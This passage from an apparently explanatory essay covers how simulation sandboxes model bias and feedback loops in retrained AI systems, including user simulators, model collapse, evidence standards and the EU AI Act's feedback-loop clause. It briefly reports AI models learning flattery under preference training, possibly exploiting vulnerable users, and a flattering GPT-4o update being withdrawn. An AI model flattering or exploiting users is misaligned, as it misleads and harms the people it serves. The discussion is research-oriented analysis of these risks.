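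These differences matter for the rating loops described earlier. If simulated users rate every answer half a point too high, the ranking of the answers stays the same, and so does the effect of preference training. If they overrate mainly flattering answers, the sandbox will exaggerate how strongly training pushes the model towards flattery. The uniformity of simulated users could instead make the sandbox understate the problem, because without rare, vulnerable users it can't show a model learning to exploit them.

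Simulators can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Tests with simulated users also underestimated the agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

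A user simulator that is more accurate for some groups than for others is particularly damaging in a study of bias. Suppose an agent helps 80% of one group and 70% of another. If the simulator is accurate for the first group but too cooperative when it imitates the second, the sandbox might show success rates of 80% and 78%, shrinking the measured gap from 10 points to 2 before the loop starts. The simulator could still match real users well overall, so researchers need to validate it separately for each group.

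These comparisons test how well a simulator imitates people, which is one part of the feedback loop. None of them retrains a model on the responses, and in the τ-Bench studies, real people did artificial tasks.

### Where sandboxes usually differ from real systems

Scale is the most obvious difference. The retraining experiments described earlier often use thousands of examples, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Because larger samples reduce only chance drift, the difference in scale probably weakens predictions of collapse more than predictions of amplification. Researchers can run a sandbox at several sizes to see whether drift changes. If drift falls from 8 points to 6 and then 4.5 with each tenfold increase in data, the effect at full scale may be small, although three sizes are too few to show that the decline will continue.

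A sandbox's training procedure may also differ from the one developers use. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) wrote in their position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that they knew of no frontier model whose developers had started pretraining from the previous model's weights. That counts against predicting what happens in pretraining from a sandbox that starts each round with the previous model's weights. Such a sandbox may still suit later stages of training, where a company may keep adjusting a model it has already released.

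Many sandboxes also leave out the filter that a company applies to its data, or use a different one. This can cause errors in either direction because some filters remove generated text and others favour it. A company can run its own filter on the sandbox's outputs. Outsiders usually have to try several public filters and report how much the results change.

Another difference is that many real models learn from a shared pool of data. In the theory presented in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, collapse depends on which models learn from which. If two models train only on each other's outputs, with no stable source of data, both collapse, and so does any model that learns from either of them, directly or through others. Developers who collect text from the web may not know whose it is, so a sandbox with one model and one clean source of human data leaves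 out a possible route for bias.

Simulations often omit how people adapt to real systems. Patro and colleagues describe how sellers may create several copies of a profile or product when a ranking system tries to share attention more fairly. Customers also arrive from search engines and price-comparison sites, and an advertisement or a "similar items" box can send them to products that the main ranking placed low. A correction that works in a closed simulation may therefore fail on a shopping site, or reward the sellers who manipulate it best.

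Developers also intervene when a model misbehaves. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, whereas a sandbox may run for ten generations without interference. Such a simulation can still be useful, but its prediction is conditional on nobody acting. A better design would include the company's release tests and a rule for withdrawing a version that fails them. Researchers could then measure how much harm accumulates before the tests detect it, which may be more useful than knowing what would happen without intervention.

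### Worst cases and realistic cases

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that research on model collapse has relied too heavily on unrealistic assumptions. They mainly criticize the assumption that new data replace old data, since developers do not delete the internet after training a model. They give more weight to studies in which computing power, the amount of data and its quality all increase, and in which data accumulate while the share produced by humans falls. On that basis, they don't expect a catastrophic rise in error.

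This is a strong objection to using replacement experiments to forecast the future of web-trained models, but it has less force elsewhere. PredPol, for example, used a limited window of past crimes, so old records did drop out of its data. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that, to their knowledge, nobody had connected the ways data accumulate with forms of collapse other than rising average error, so their reassuring result about error doesn't show what happens to bias.

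They also acknowledge the counterargument that too much caution may do less harm than failing to anticipate a real problem. A worst case can also help researchers identify which condition protects a system. *When Models Don't Collapse* proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the human share of accumulated data approaches zero. The samples must grow as the loop continues, but only very slowly. Its artificial counterexamples show that this protection depends on the assumptions. Researchers who looked only at realistic cases might attribute the protection to the accumulated data alone.

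What a sandbox result implies about the real system depends on whether the sandbox is easier or harder than reality. Krauth and colleagues regard failure in a simple simulation as strong evidence against a recommender, but they warn that success doesn't guarantee good performance with real users. This makes sense because their simulation is easier to handle than reality. If a loop is deliberately harsher than reality, stability is reassuring, but failure is only weak evidence of a real problem.

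Researchers have to check that extreme conditions are actually worse than realistic ones for the metric they care about. In experiments by Kovač and colleagues, Wikipedia text lost the most quality and variety at intermediate shares of generated data, so an entirely synthetic loop would not necessarily have been the worst case. Testing several points between realistic and extreme conditions is safer.

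### Which claims the evidence can support

The table grades claims by the evidence a sandbox needs to support them. Each row also requires the evidence in the rows above it, except that ranking remedies sometimes requires less knowledge of the real system than predicting the direction of change.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism can occur | A judge's slight preference can make flattery common | Verified code, control arms and repeated lineages |
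| Some factors matter more than others | Crime discovery outside hot spots matters more than inside them | Results across defensible ranges for every uncertain assumption |
| Bias will move in a certain direction in this system | The tagger will call more women nurses | The same direction in a rebuilt sandbox, and real measurements of the factors that could reverse it |
| One remedy works better than another | Better calibration helps more than extra human labels | The same order across assumptions and simulators, preferably with a live comparison |
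| The bias will change by a certain amount | The gap will grow by 4 to 6 points | Accurate predictions of later data held back, and a known data mix |
| The change will happen by a certain time | The gap will pass 10 points within three releases | Several successful advance predictions of real releases, including how developers respond |

Predicting which of two remedies works better can be easier than predicting the direction in which bias will change, because some errors affect both remedies equally. If a sandbox overstates the feedback loop's effect on bias by 50% in every arm, the better remedy may still rank first. This advantage disappears when an error affects one remedy more than the other. For example, a filter may work very well on simulated data with obvious mistakes but do nothing about a real model's subtler ones.

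Rankings can also change with the amount of data. Krauth and colleagues compared two versions of matrix factorisation. The Bayesian version was the strongest performer with 100,000 initial ratings, but it did worse than the simpler version with only 1,000. The low-data comparison used a single trial, so it is weak evidence about these two methods, but it is a good reason to repeat a comparison of remedies with the amount of data a company will actually use.

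Claiming that a feedback loop is safe requires unusually strong evidence. Researchers would have to show that the sandbox can detect the smallest change that matters, run enough lineages to find rare failures, and test every group that the system could harm. Even then, the claim would only cover the assumptions they tested. A narrower claim, such as that no lineage exceeded a 5-point gap under a stated range of conditions, is easier to defend and easier for others to check.

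### What a sandbox could show under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a clause about feedback loops in high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or help decide university admissions. It would not normally apply to a film recommender. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, paragraph 4 covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that possibly biased outputs will influence the input for future operations, and must address any such feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

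The clause does not apply yet. Under an amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education, employment and law enforcement. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

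It is unclear which retraining loops the clause covers. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read it as applying to systems that learn online, meaning they keep updating as new data arrive. They add that developers of other high-risk systems may still have to deal with feedback loops, because Article 15(1) requires appropriate accuracy and consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle. A company that trains a new model from scratch once a year seems to fall between these cases.

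The Act does not define "consistent" performance either. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure consistency by the variance of a metric over time, with low variance indicating consistency. Variance would be a poor test for drift because it ignores the order of the values. Yearly gaps of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 points have the same variance as gaps of 13, 10, 14, 11 and 12, but only the first series rises steadily, so a regulator would also need to look at the trend.

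Technical standards may settle some of these questions. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the later dates give the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply. A system that follows a standard approved by the Commission is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The amended Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15.

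The clause doesn't require a simulation, but a developer could use a sandbox to show that it had identified how outputs return as data and had compared several remedies. If one remedy reduced drift under every plausible assumption and the developer chose a weaker one, the regulator could ask how that choice reduces the risk "as far as possible". The sandbox could also help set an alarm threshold, for example by estimating how large a gap would be unlikely to arise by chance in one release.

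A regulator would have reason to ask for a dated plan, written before the runs, as well as the final graph. Nolte and colleagues point to research on "fairness hacking", in which a developer selects the metrics that make a system look best. The plan would make this harder. The submission should also include all the lineages, the assumptions under which the remedy failed, and results for each affected group. The developer could add a forecast for the next release and commit to comparing it with live data. If the forecast was wrong, the regulator would have a concrete reason to question the sandbox, and the developer would know which measurements to repeat.
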